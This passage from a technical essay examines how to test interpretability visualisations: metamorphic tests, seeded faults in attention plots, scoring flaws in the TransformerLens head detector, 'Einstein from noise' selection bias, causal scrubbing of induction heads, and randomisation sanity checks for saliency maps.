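where the equals sign can mean identical pixels or something looser, such as bars in the same order of height. Two kinds of failure are possible. The picture may change a lot when the data has hardly changed, or it may stay the same when the data has changed a lot. McNutt and colleagues take over the names "hallucinator" and "confuser" for these from earlier work on visualisation design.

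They built four tests, all of which expect the picture to stay the same, or measure how far it does:

- *Shuffle* changes the order of the rows in the data file. If a scatter plot then looks different, some points are hiding others, and the order of drawing decides which ones the viewer sees.
- *Bootstrap* draws a new random sample, with repetition, from the records behind each bar of a bar chart. If the bars often change places, the ranking may depend on a few unusual records.
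- *Contract Records* cuts every bar down to the number of records in the smallest one, to see whether the ranking depends on unequal sample sizes.
- *Randomize* shuffles the links between values and categories. Here a chart that stays much the same is the bad sign, because the difference it showed did not depend on the categories.

They tried the last three on 600 simulated datasets, each drawn as a two-bar chart. Each bar started as the average of a group of 50 values, with both groups drawn from the same distribution. The researchers then altered the second group's mean, size, spread or number of outliers at five strengths, with 30 datasets for each combination. Bar heights generally became less stable under the tests as the data problems grew. This supports the idea but doesn't give an error rate, because the researchers did not set a threshold and count how many poor charts it would catch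 or how many sound ones it would flag.

McNutt and colleagues assume that the charting software is free of errors and look for problems in the combination of data and design. Someone who doubts the software can instead test it with data and a design they understand, so that a failed test suggests a bug in the code. McNutt and colleagues describe earlier work in which Donaldson and colleagues used metamorphic testing to find more than 60 bugs in commercial graphics systems. Donaldson's team altered graphics programs in ways that should not affect the image, such as adding instructions that never run.

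Attention plots need their own relations, because token order matters and shuffling the tokens should change the plot. Two such relations can be tested without knowing what the attention head does. Adding a token to the end of a text should not change the existing rows of a GPT-type model's attention pattern. Analysing a text alone or in a batch should give the same pattern, apart from rounding.

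### Three seeded faults

A developer can check a test by seeding a fault, which means planting a known error to see whether the test fails. The table shows what happens with three faults, using the ideal matrix for A B C A B C and a plot without a colour bar. It assumes that the tests read their numbers back from the finished figure and that the developer approved the baseline image before the fault entered the code. Each row uses a different metamorphic test. The last column is a judgement about viewers, not a measurement.

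| Seeded fault | Invariants | Known matrix | Metamorphic test | Baseline image | Viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped axes | Found | Found | Found by adding a token | Found | Would probably notice |
| Stripe one column too far left | Missed | Found | Missed by lengthening the block | Found | Would probably miss it in a long text |
| Colour scale that reaches full colour at 0.2 | Missed | Missed | Found by moving weight | Missed | Might notice |

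With swapped axes, the rows add up to 3, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and five of the six weights lie above the main diagonal. If a token D is added to the end of the prompt, D's weight on the first position appears in the first row instead of a new seventh row, which changes a row that should stay the same. If the tests had read the matrix before the plotting function swapped its axes, neither the invariant checks nor the comparison with the known answer would have caught the fault.

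A metamorphic test that checks only how far the stripe moves can't detect a constant offset, so the shifted stripe passes. When the repeated block grows from three tokens to four, a correct stripe moves from two places below the main diagonal to three, and the faulty stripe moves from three places to four. Both move by one. With six labelled tokens, a careful viewer could still see that the second A attends to the first A instead of the first B, but with a hundred tokens they would have to count cells.

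The baseline test misses the colour fault because the ideal matrix contains only zeros and ones, and a scale that reaches full colour at 0.2 draws both as before. A better test matrix has values in between, such as 0.8 on the first position and 0.2 on the stripe in each of the last three rows. The baseline test would then fail, and so would a metamorphic test that moves weight to the stripe, changing these values to 0.6 and 0.4. The stripe should become darker, but on the faulty scale all four values get full colour and the two pictures are identical, which makes the plot a confuser. A viewer's only clue is two completely dark cells in a row whose weights should sum to one, and that clue disappears if the plot leaves out the first column to save space. The developer could also have found the fault by checking that the colour limits are 0 and 1. McNutt and colleagues similarly say that flipped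 axes are easier to find by reading the chart's specification than by testing how the picture changes.

### Bugs in widely used visualisation software

Evidence that such tests find real bugs comes from scientific visualisation, where programs draw the results of simulations and medical scans. In *The Need for Verifiable Visualization*, Kirby and Silva (2008) argued that this software should meet the same standards as the simulations it displays. They borrowed the engineering terms validation, which means checking whether a mathematical model represents the physical world well enough, and verification, which means checking whether the code represents the mathematical model well enough. In interpretability, testing the drawing and the computation is verification, while checking whether a method measures what its users think it measures is closer to validation.

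Kirby and Silva searched papers from the IEEE Visualization conference from 2003 to 2007 for any form of the words "verify" and "validate". Fewer than half contained one. Among the papers they read more closely, only a handful discussed either idea. Researchers typically defended their pictures by comparing them with physical observations, the output of other programs, or an expert's opinion. To show what these comparisons could miss, Kirby and Silva described programs that show a flow by simulating dye carried along in it. A common shortcut smears the dye and can change its total amount, so a scientist may see spreading that isn't in the data. Checking that the amount of dye stays constant is an invariant test, like checking that attention rows sum to one.

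A year later, Etiene, Scheidegger and colleagues put the proposal into practice in *Verifiable Visualization for Isosurface Extraction*. An isosurface is a surface on which some quantity has a constant value, the three-dimensional counterpart of a contour line. Programs approximate it with small triangles. The researchers chose a surface they knew exactly, a sphere of radius 1, and computed the values of x² + y² + z² − 1 on a grid of points. They gave these values to six programs and measured how far the resulting triangles were from the sphere. Then they repeated the measurement several times, halving the grid spacing h each time.

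The test depends on how quickly the error shrinks. For small h, the error E should follow

E ≈ αhᵖ, and therefore log E ≈ log α + p log h,

where α is a constant. On a graph of log E against log h, p is the slope of the line, and mathematical analysis gives the value it should have. With the usual straight-line interpolation between grid points, p should be 2 for the positions of the triangles' corners, so halving the spacing should divide the error by four. For the directions the triangles face, p should be 1.

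A widely used program in the Visualization Toolkit (VTK) had slopes of 1.94 and 0.93, close to the expected values. Two others, Macet and Dual Contouring, had slopes of about 1 for position and slightly below zero for direction, so the directions did not improve as the grid became finer. Etiene and colleagues found that the code limited a search procedure to a fixed number of steps, which cut the search short on fine grids. After they repaired Dual Contouring, its slopes were 1.96 and 0.96. Macet was harder to fix because every repair that restored the expected accuracy produced badly shaped triangles.

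Both faulty programs had behaved well on coarse grids. Dual Contouring also passed when the researchers replaced the sphere with a flat plane, which straight-line interpolation can reproduce exactly. As with the matrix of zeros and ones, the correct answer was so simple that the faulty program could produce it too.

The group later tested volume rendering, which creates an image of a solid object by sending an imaginary ray through the data for each pixel and adding up light and opacity in small steps. In *Verifying Volume Rendering Using Discretization Error Analysis*, Etiene, Jönsson and colleagues first showed why a single picture with a known answer may not be enough to reveal a bug. They planted an error in the formula that interpolates between data points. The largest error in the image was 0.0036, compared with 0.0034 for the correct program. A tester couldn't tell from either number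 which program is faulty, and the images look almost the same.

They therefore measured errors over a series of refinements, as before. Halving the step along each ray should halve the error, while storing the same data on a finer grid should leave it unchanged. The tests revealed unexpected behaviour in both packages they examined, VTK and Voreen:

- In one VTK module, some rays crossed only half of the object. When the researchers shortened the steps, the error hardly fell, with a slope of 0.02 instead of 1. After a change to the code, the slope was 0.92 over most of the range.
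- Another VTK module took between 195 and 199 steps where it should have taken 200. The images before and after the repair were "indistinguishable to the human eye".
- Voreen read its data at slightly wrong positions. It assumed that the outermost values lay on the edge of the volume, when the graphics system placed them half a cell inside. Voreen's developers confirmed that this was a bug and planned to adopt the correction.

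These results are good evidence that ordinary use and inspection can leave errors in established software. They are weaker evidence about what viewers can see, because nobody asked viewers to look for the faults. The half-length rays left dark lines in a scan of a carp that were visible to anyone who suspected them. The missing steps were invisible, but Etiene and colleagues concede that they may have been harmless, except that small errors can hide larger ones. They also warn that an unexpected slope isn't always caused by a bug. Voreen's slope was wrong in one test because the program deliberately stops following a ray once its remaining contribution is small, and adjusting the threshold for stopping restored the expected slope.

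The researchers then deliberately introduced faults into VTK to see which ones their test would miss. It missed an error in the green and blue colours because it checked only the red values, and it missed two swapped coefficients because they happened to be equal in the test data. The revised tests caught both faults. Another fault, a loop that covered slightly the wrong range, remained undetected even after further changes.

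The same method could test some interpretability tools, such as Integrated Gradients, which samples its path at a limited number of points, much as a volume renderer samples a ray. In the simplest version of the sum, doubling the number of points should roughly halve the error once there are enough of them. The mistake in Voreen is also easy to make with Grad-CAM, where the software stretches a coarse grid over a photograph. If a grid of 7 by 7 cells covers a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell is 32 pixels across and the centre of the first lies 16 pixels from the edge. A program that places the first value on the edge shifts the heat there by 16 pixels, while the middle of the map stays in place. Viewers are unlikely to notice because Grad-CAM maps are already blurry, but a test that sets a single corner cell to a high value and checks where the peak appears would find the error.

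## How does a program recognise an expected attention pattern?

A program needs a matrix of the expected attention values to recognise an attention pattern, along with a rule for scoring how closely a head matches it. It can then score every head in a model, including heads that a person would never inspect. But the score also depends on the rule and the input text, so the same score can mean different things when either changes.

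### The head detector in TransformerLens

TransformerLens has a function for this called detect_head, and TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) shows its source code. The user supplies a model, a text and an expected pattern, and the function returns one score per attention head. Users can provide their own matrix or choose one of three built-in patterns, which the function constructs from the tokens:

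- For a *previous-token head*, it places 1s directly below the main diagonal and 0s everywhere else.
- For a *duplicate-token head*, it compares every token with every earlier one and places a 1 wherever the two are the same.
- For an *induction head*, it takes the duplicate-token pattern and shifts it one column to the right, so that each 1 moves from the earlier copy to the token after it. It then fills the first column with 0s, because the shift wraps the last column round to the front.

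On A B C A B C, the duplicate-token pattern has 1s in row 4, column 1; row 5, column 2; and row 6, column 3. The shift moves them to columns 2, 3 and 4, which are the three stripe cells of the ideal matrix. All other cells are 0, so the built-in pattern leaves out the attention that an ideal head gives to the first position in the first three rows.

The function builds the expected pattern from the tokens, so the positional head described earlier fails when the repeated block is longer. The head matches all three expected cells on A B C A B C but none of the four on A B C D A B C D.

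The function offers two measures of how well a head matches. Let A be the head's attention matrix, D the expected pattern and n the number of tokens. The default measure, "mul", multiplies the two matrices cell by cell and divides by the head's total attention:

mul score = Σ(A × D) ÷ ΣA.

If D contains only 0s and 1s, this is the share of the head's attention that falls on the expected cells. The other measure, "abs", adds up the differences:

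abs score = 1 − Σ|A − D| ÷ n.

The code multiplies the mean difference over all n² cells by n, which is equivalent, then rounds to three decimal places. The TransformerLens documentation, *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for testing precise predictions. For example, if someone predicts 0.2 of the attention on one token and 0.8 on another, "abs" gives a lower score when the head reverses those values, while "mul" with 1s in both cells gives the same score either way.

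Users can also exclude two sets of cells from the comparison. One option excludes the main diagonal, where each token attends to itself. The other option is named after the start token, but it excludes the first column whatever token is there.

### What the scores mean

The table shows how five invented heads score against the built-in induction pattern on the sequence A B C A B C. The "partial" head attends to the first position during the first copy of A B C. During the second copy, it puts 0.4 of its attention on the stripe and 0.6 on the previous token. The last head spreads its attention evenly over all the positions it can attend to.

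| Head | mul | mul, first position excluded | abs | abs, first position excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal induction head | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Always attends to first position | 0 | undefined | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Partial induction head | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Previous-token head | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| Even spread | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.29 | 0.11 |

The ideal head's three resting cells hold 1 where the expected pattern has 0, so the differences add up to 3 and the "abs" score is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Excluding the first column removes those differences and raises the score to 1.0. The head that always attends to the first position has the same three differences, plus two in each of the last three rows, where it has a 1 in the wrong cell and a 0 in the right one. Its differences add up to 9, so its score is 1 − 9/6 = −0.5. With the first column excluded, it differs from the expected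 pattern only in the three missing stripe cells, and the score is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

The exclusion therefore changes what a threshold means. A perfect induction head has an "abs" score of 0.5 without the exclusion, and an idle head has the same score with it. With the exclusion, the idle head, which puts no attention on the stripe, also scores higher than the partial head.

This problem is worse on texts with little repetition. Suppose r of the n tokens have exactly one earlier copy. With the first position excluded, an ideal head still scores 1 on "abs", but an idle head scores 1 − r/n. In a 100-token paragraph with five such tokens, the idle head scores 0.95.

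With "mul", excluding the first position makes the idle head's score zero divided by zero. Real heads always put at least a little attention on every available position, so in practice the program divides one tiny number by another. If a head puts 99.9 per cent of its attention on the first position and four fifths of the remainder on the stripe, it scores 0.8. The score alone doesn't distinguish this head from one that puts most of its attention on the stripe.

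A user can avoid much of this by supplying the full ideal matrix, including the resting cells, and using "abs" without exclusions. The ideal head then scores 1 and the idle head scores 0, but the user has to predict where the head will rest. TransformerLens also normally adds a start token, which changes the scores because the text then has seven tokens. With the built-in pattern, the ideal head's "abs" score becomes 0.43 without the exclusion and stays at 1.0 with it. The idle head scores −0.43 without the exclusion and 0.57 with it.

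The code can also ignore the user's settings without warning. If the user supplies a list of texts and the name of a built-in pattern, the function calls itself once for each text but does not pass on the settings, so it uses "mul" with no exclusions. Someone who requests "abs" with the first position excluded, and sets a threshold of 0.8, would therefore reject even ideal induction heads on texts like A B C A B C. The project's coverage report, which shows the source code and records which parts the tests run, does not list this branch as skipped, so the tests apparently ran it without checking that it kept the settings.

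The second problem is that "mul" applies its exclusions by writing zeros into the original attention matrix, not a copy. If the user supplied stored activations and later plots the head from them, the first column is blank, and a viewer could conclude that the head never attends to the first token. Rescoring the ideal head from those activations without the exclusion would still give 1.0 instead of 0.5.

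### When a token has several earlier copies

Texts that repeat a sequence more than once cause another difficulty. In A B C A B C A B C, the third A has two earlier copies, so its row in the expected pattern contains two 1s. Each row of attention weights sums to one, so no head can match the pattern exactly. With the first position excluded, the ideal head's "abs" score falls from 1.0 with two copies of the sequence to 0.67 with three and 0.25 with four. Without the exclusion, an idle head scores −1.5 with four copies, which is below the documented minimum of −1.

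Induction heads differ in which repetitions of a phrase they attend to. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in a row. One induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. A fourth also attended to tokens around the expected ones. When they scrambled the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it.

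A viewer can see these differences in the attention plots, but scores against the built-in pattern don't reflect some of them. If three heads put all their attention on tokens that followed earlier copies, they get the same score on both measures, however they divide it among those tokens. Distinguishing the heads requires a separate expected pattern for each, for example with 1s only for the first copy or only for the latest.

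### Random repetition and ordinary text

An induction score avoids the problem of resting by averaging attention only over pairs of positions where induction is possible. On A B C A B C, these pairs are the three stripe cells, so the ideal head scores 1 and the idle head scores 0. Olsson and colleagues calculated their prefix-matching score this way, on repeated random tokens.

This test shows what a head does when induction is one of the few useful strategies available. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an opinion piece by a researcher who had worked at the safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the test reveals little about what the head usually does. A head might do something complicated on normal prose and fall back on induction only when random tokens remove everything else it could use.

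The piece gives an example from research on how GPT-2 identifies who receives an object in a sentence. Four heads were in the top 10 per cent for both prefix matching and copying, but only two of them copied a name into the model's prediction. The other two supplied information to heads that guided the name copiers. The piece also reports that some heads in GPT-2 depend heavily on distant text but have low induction scores. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate a head, and a low one doesn't show that the head ignores earlier text.

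A program can calculate the same average on ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool for exploring attention heads that does this. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's language models. To calculate a head's induction score, the tool finds places in a standard dataset where a token has occurred before and averages the head's attention to the token after the earlier copy.

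Scoring a head on prose measures its behaviour on the kind of text the model normally handles, but the score is harder to interpret. A common word such as "the" may have dozens of earlier copies. If the program counts each as a separate pair, a head that attends only to the latest will get a low average. A head may also be inactive when a repeated word doesn't help the model predict what comes next. Comparing the scores on prose and random tokens is more informative than using either alone. A head that scores high on random tokens and low on prose can do literal induction but may rarely do it.

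### Program and viewer on the same heads

HeadVis combines automatic scores with human inspection. It plots all the heads by score, and the user can open one to see its attention in passages from the dataset. The user can also see which active learned features the head is matching. These features come from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many.

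Luger and colleagues used the induction score to find a head that seemed to do ordinary induction. In one passage, however, its strongest attention went from the word "gleam", which had not appeared before, to the line break after "dream". The feature analysis indicated that the head matched words by vowel sound and then copied what followed, here a line break. Luger and colleagues call this "fuzzy" induction and found other heads that matched words across languages, opposites, or relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle".

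The induction score misses these matches because it looks for identical tokens. TransformerLens' built-in pattern would also have a row of zeros for "gleam", so the head's attention there would count as an error. A developer could add rhymes to the expected pattern, but only after someone had noticed that rhymes mattered, as happened here through browsing.

In another case, a program found a limit to a head's behaviour that browsing had missed. The head, in an early layer, helps the model keep track of the width of a line of text. It also links the parts of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, so that "776" attends to "1" in "1776". The model splits all years from 1000 to 1999 this way, and both the attention plots and the feature analysis suggested that the head linked the tokens in all of them. Luger and colleagues then put one year after another into the same prompt and found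 that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

They do not explain the cut-off. A viewer would be unlikely to discover it, because a few examples such as 1776 and 1945 all fit the broader rule. The viewer would have to see several years from the late 1980s or 1990s and recognise that the faint attention there was not an accident. A program can try all thousand years, provided that someone has first suggested varying the year.

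The third case shows how a clear test result can mislead someone about a head's overall role. Luger and colleagues noticed that a head often attended between places and people, but couldn't see why. After trying a few sentences of their own, they suspected that the head attended to whatever did not belong. They then generated 185 sentences, each of which listed five cities as being in one country, although one city was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. Random ranking would have produced this result about 20 per cent of the time.

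But when they returned to natural text, many passages still didn't clearly fit this pattern. Some were not about places at all, while others mentioned places from a single region, with no odd one out. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, where an earlier head had added information about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, but the median for 51 other African countries was only 0.27, so naming a different country did not guarantee strong attention.

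The 98 per cent result is good evidence that the head can suppress attention between a country and its own cities, but it doesn't measure how much of the head's normal activity that suppression explains. A pattern defined on tokens wouldn't explain the attention to "a", because the relevant information isn't in the word itself.

Another head helps select answers to multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues had a loose idea that it marked relevant content to be repeated. Everything they saw fitted this idea, but they concede that it was too vague to test. If they had described it more clearly, a program could have checked it on every passage in the dataset.

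These four cases show that browsing and scoring can fail on different things, even when the same people use both. They don't provide error rates for people or programs, because the researchers selected the heads, knew the scores when they looked, and used feature analysis alongside the attention plots.

### Choosing the best of many matches

A program that scores hundreds of heads will always have a highest-scoring head to show. How impressive that head looks by chance depends on how much of the pattern the text tests. Suppose each head picks one available position at random for each token and puts all its attention there. On A B C A B C, the last three tokens have four, five and six positions to choose from, so a head matches the entire stripe with probability

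1/4 × 1/5 × 1/6 = 1/120.

Among 144 such heads, the chance of at least one perfect stripe is about 70 per cent. With a repeated block of ten random tokens, the chance for a single head falls to about one in 670 billion. A longer text therefore makes accidental stripes very unlikely, and a statistical correction for the number of heads also helps guard against them. Neither measure rules out a positional head, because its stripe does not arise by chance.

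Structural biologists have encountered a more surprising form of the problem in cryo-electron microscopy, which uses electrons to photograph frozen molecules. The images are so noisy that researchers must average many of them to see a molecule's shape. They must first find the molecules and line them up, often by comparing each image with a template of the expected shape.

The "Einstein from noise" experiment uses images of pure noise and a photograph of Albert Einstein as the template. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the biologist Helen Saibil, reprints the result from a 2009 paper by Shatsky and colleagues, in which Einstein's face appears from 1,000 of these images. In *Avoiding the pitfalls of single particle cryo-electron microscopy*, Henderson (2013) used the experiment to warn researchers who honestly believe that their images contain a molecule. His warning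 was part of a dispute over a published structure of an HIV molecule, in which critics questioned whether the images contained anything but noise.

Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, analyse the version in which researchers use every image and only shift it. For each noise image nᵢ, the program tries every possible shift of the template x and keeps the one that correlates best. It then moves the noise image into line with the template and averages the M results to get x̂. If Tₗ means "shift by l pixels", the match between the average and the template is

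⟨x̂, x⟩ = (1/M) Σᵢ maxₗ ⟨nᵢ, Tₗx⟩.

For any fixed shift, noise is as likely to correlate negatively as positively with the template, so the average would approach zero. But the program picks the shift with the largest correlation for each image, and the largest of many correlations is usually positive. Averaging then removes the parts that differ between images and keeps the slight resemblance to the template that they share. Balanov and colleagues prove that the phases of the average, which largely determine where edges and contours lie, approach those of the template as the number of images, M, grows. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/M, so adding more noise images makes the false picture clearer.

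Selecting images can produce the same effect without moving them. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of model bias underlying the phenomenon of "Einstein from noise"*, generated two million noise images of 120 by 120 pixels. Even the one most similar to Einstein had a correlation of just 0.039 with his photograph and looked like noise. When they averaged the 800 best matches, however, the correlation rose to 0.650 and a blurred face appeared. For n images of p pixels each, of which the researcher keeps the best m, they show that the correlation is approximately

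√(2γ ÷ (1 + 2γ)), where γ = (m/p) ln(n/m).

This gives 0.68 for their example, close to the simulated value. The single best match looks so poor because a good match would have to agree with the template across 14,400 independent pixels, whereas the six-token test checks only three cells. For large pictures, then, the main danger comes from averaging the selected matches.

Widely used software can carry such a bias from one stage to the next. In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025) searched 1,000 images of pure noise for patches that correlated with views of a ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine. They extracted 200,000 patches and passed them to a separate program, which sorted and averaged them without being given the ribosome views. The averages still closely resembled the ribosome. When they repeated the search with a different molecule, the averages resembled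 that molecule instead.

The same could happen with attention plots. If a researcher shows a head's typical behaviour by averaging its attention over the passages where it best matches the stripe, some of the stripe would come from the selection. A plot of the highest-scoring head has the same problem if it uses the text that produced the score, because the program chose the head for having that stripe. Choosing heads or passages with one set of texts and drawing the figure from another reduces this problem, because accidental matches are unlikely to recur in the second set.

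Biologists take similar precautions by processing independent sets of images separately. *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions* (Heymann, 2015) also proposes using the structure recovered from noise as a baseline for judging how much better real images do. An equivalent for attention would be to run the entire search, including the selection, on a system known to lack induction heads.

### Testing heads that people chose by eye

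People can also choose heads by looking at their attention patterns and then use a program to test what those heads do. Redwood Research did this with causal scrubbing. *Some common confusion about induction heads* cites their test as evidence against the standard account of induction. In causal scrubbing, researchers list the parts of the computation that matter under their hypothesis, then replace the inputs to all the other parts with values from unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict the next token about as well as before.

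The model had only two layers, each with eight attention heads. The researchers looked at the second layer's attention patterns on a sentence that repeats "Dursley" and picked out two likely induction heads, and they also identified a previous-token head in the first layer by eye. To check whether the induction heads mattered, they gave those heads unrelated text while the rest of the model received the original. The prediction error rose from 0.160 to 0.213, so the induction heads did contribute.

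They then tested the usual explanation of induction heads. In this explanation, the previous-token head marks each token with the identity of the one before it, and the induction head finds a mark that matches the current token and copies the marked token. If the explanation were complete, scrubbing everything else would leave the error at 0.160. It recovered only 35 per cent of the difference between 0.160 and 0.213.

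The parts of the explanation did better when tested separately. The claim about what the head copies recovered 90 per cent, the claim about the marks 79 per cent, and the claim about how the head searches 51 per cent. The researchers found that the heads also used matches several tokens long and information from other first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token. An explanation with these details added recovered just under 90 per cent.

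Inspection identified heads that mattered here, but the usual explanation of the stripe was seriously incomplete. The test favoured that explanation, because the researchers measured only predictions after tokens for which induction is especially useful. The model was tiny, so the result doesn't show how complete the explanation would be for larger models. An attention pattern can't show this either, because heads that find the same token in different ways may produce identical stripes.

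### Finding patterns without a template

A program can also group attention patterns by similarity without being given an expected pattern. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, tried this on three versions of StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. They treated each attention matrix as an image 256 tokens wide and used 72 million attention patterns to train a neural network to reconstruct images with half their area hidden.

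To reconstruct the hidden half, the network has to learn which shapes commonly occur. Katzy and colleagues used the network's internal summary of each matrix to group similar patterns, separately for every head. The groups included diagonals and vertical lines that researchers already knew. They also included nested squares, which the team had not seen described before and which a detector with three built-in patterns could not have reported.

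People still had to decide what the groups meant, so the problems of human inspection returned. Katzy and colleagues say that one group with a strong diagonal resembles an induction head. They also fed the models random tokens from the entire vocabulary, which seldom repeat and so give little opportunity for induction, and found a pattern that closely resembled that group. This suggests that at least some of the diagonals come from heads that attend to nearby positions whatever the tokens are. Scoring the heads on repeated random blocks of different lengths would help settle the question.

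The squares did not appear in the random-token examples, which suggests that they depend on the input. The paper takes their absence as a sign that the squares reflect meaningful computation. But computer code has regular line breaks and brackets, so the squares might reflect its layout more than any task the model is performing.

The grouping also separated squares of different sizes, although they looked like versions of the same pattern, because the network responds to the whole image rather than to the shapes within it. The researchers trained the network only on attention patterns from correct predictions, so it may be worse at representing patterns from incorrect ones.

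To test whether the groups carried useful information, Katzy and colleagues had another program use them to predict whether StarCoder2's next token was correct. The program was right 55 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They then switched off the heads the program relied on most. Switching off a few could improve StarCoder2's accuracy by up to 13.6 percentage points on a test set in which half its original predictions were wrong, but switching off too many destroyed its ability to do the task. The groups therefore contain some information about how the model is performing, but they don't explain what the heads compute.

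## Does the picture depend on the trained model at all?

If a tool draws much the same picture for a trained network and for one with random weights, the picture can't show what the trained network has learned. A randomisation test checks for this by replacing a model's weights or training labels with random ones and seeing whether the visualisation changes. Several popular saliency methods failed such tests in 2018. The result can depend on the images and on how the tester measures change, but a failure is still a serious warning. It is much stronger evidence than a pass, because even a map of pure noise can pass. Researchers have since applied similar tests to sparse autoencoders and other newer tools, and found that random systems sometimes score almost as well as trained ones.

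### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues carried out the weight-replacement tests mentioned earlier. They first compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. An edge detector uses no neural network or training data, yet its pictures closely resembled several of the saliency maps. Some of its pictures also highlighted parts of the photograph that seemed relevant to the predicted class. The researchers point out that a viewer who takes those edges for an explanation of the prediction risks confirmation bias.

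In their first test, they replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, starting at the output and working back to the layers nearest the image. They randomised the largest network, a photograph classifier called Inception v3, in 17 steps. After each step, they redrew the maps for the same photographs and compared them with the originals. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others trained, and got similar results.

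The second test used new networks trained on images with shuffled labels, so that a handwritten 3 might carry the label 7. These networks could only memorise the labels. They reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Their weights are not random, but they contain nothing about how the shape of a digit relates to its correct label. A map that is the same for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels can't explain that relationship.

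Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues count them as passing. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient method that produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values as it works back through the network. It failed, with maps that did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backprop maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the prediction.

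To see how an untrained network can draw an outline, the researchers analysed a network with a single layer. It slides a filter of 3 by 3 weights over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest to get a score S. The derivative of S with respect to the pixel in row i and column j is

∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ a₍ᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ₎ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1,

where w is the filter and a is 1 wherever the filter's response was positive and 0 elsewhere. In an area of uniform brightness, all nine responses have the same sign, so neighbouring pixels get the same value. Near an edge, some responses are positive and others are not, so the value changes. The edges therefore show up for almost any filter, trained or random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that deep networks behave similarly.

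### How the similarity measure affects the verdict

Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the image were harder to judge. In the example photograph, the bird remained recognisable after several steps of randomisation. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation was consistent with this when Adebayo and colleagues used absolute values, which show only how much each pixel matters. When they kept the signs, which show whether a pixel raises or lowers the score, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

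The rank correlation between two maps can change greatly depending on whether it uses signed or absolute values. Both methods multiply a gradient by the difference between each pixel and a blank image. If the blank image is black, every black background pixel gets zero, whatever the network has learned. Suppose a digit of uniform brightness covers a fifth of the image, and someone draws two maps using gradients from a random-number generator. The maps share only the shape of the digit, but the rank correlation of their absolute values is about 0.98, because the same four fifths of the pixels tie for the lowest rank in both. With the signs included, the expected correlation is zero.

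Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied to an early version of the study in *A Note about* (2018). They redrew the maps of handwritten digits as the network became more random and printed the sum of the raw scores under each map. As described earlier, this sum is tied to the network's scores, so it depends on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues had rescaled each map to a fixed range, which hides the sum from viewers. They defended the rescaling by arguing that such properties would not affect how people perceive the maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, count Integrated Gradients as passing once the signs are included.

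The numbers depend on the trained model, but the shape that a viewer notices comes largely from the image. A developer can recover some of the lost information by drawing positive and negative values in different colours, but the digit remained clearly visible in such maps even for networks trained on shuffled labels. Leaving out the multiplication by the image is more effective. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), versions of Integrated Gradients without that step looked random for a network trained on shuffled labels, while the usual versions kept the structure of the image.

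Even Grad-CAM's pass depends on how similarity is measured. Adebayo and colleagues also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps of Inception v3 were among those that changed least, close to the Guided Backprop maps that had failed. Some later users of the test report more than one measure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that rank correlation fell more steeply than ordinary correlation after the final classification layer was randomised. A tester who chooses the measure after seeing the maps can sometimes get the verdict they prefer.

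### Can a sound method fail?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a method look worse than it is. A standard image of a handwritten digit shows one centred object on a black background. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a map for a random network may reasonably highlight it too, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps can then agree even if the method works correctly. Many photographs in ImageNet, the collection used to train Inception v3, also show a single centred object.

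They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the tester uses, so a comparison on one task can't separate the effect of the model from that of the images. They propose averaging over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) × P(t | x).

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map of image x for a model trained on task t, M′ is the random model, and P(t | x) is the probability that the image belongs to task t. The original test considers only the natural task.

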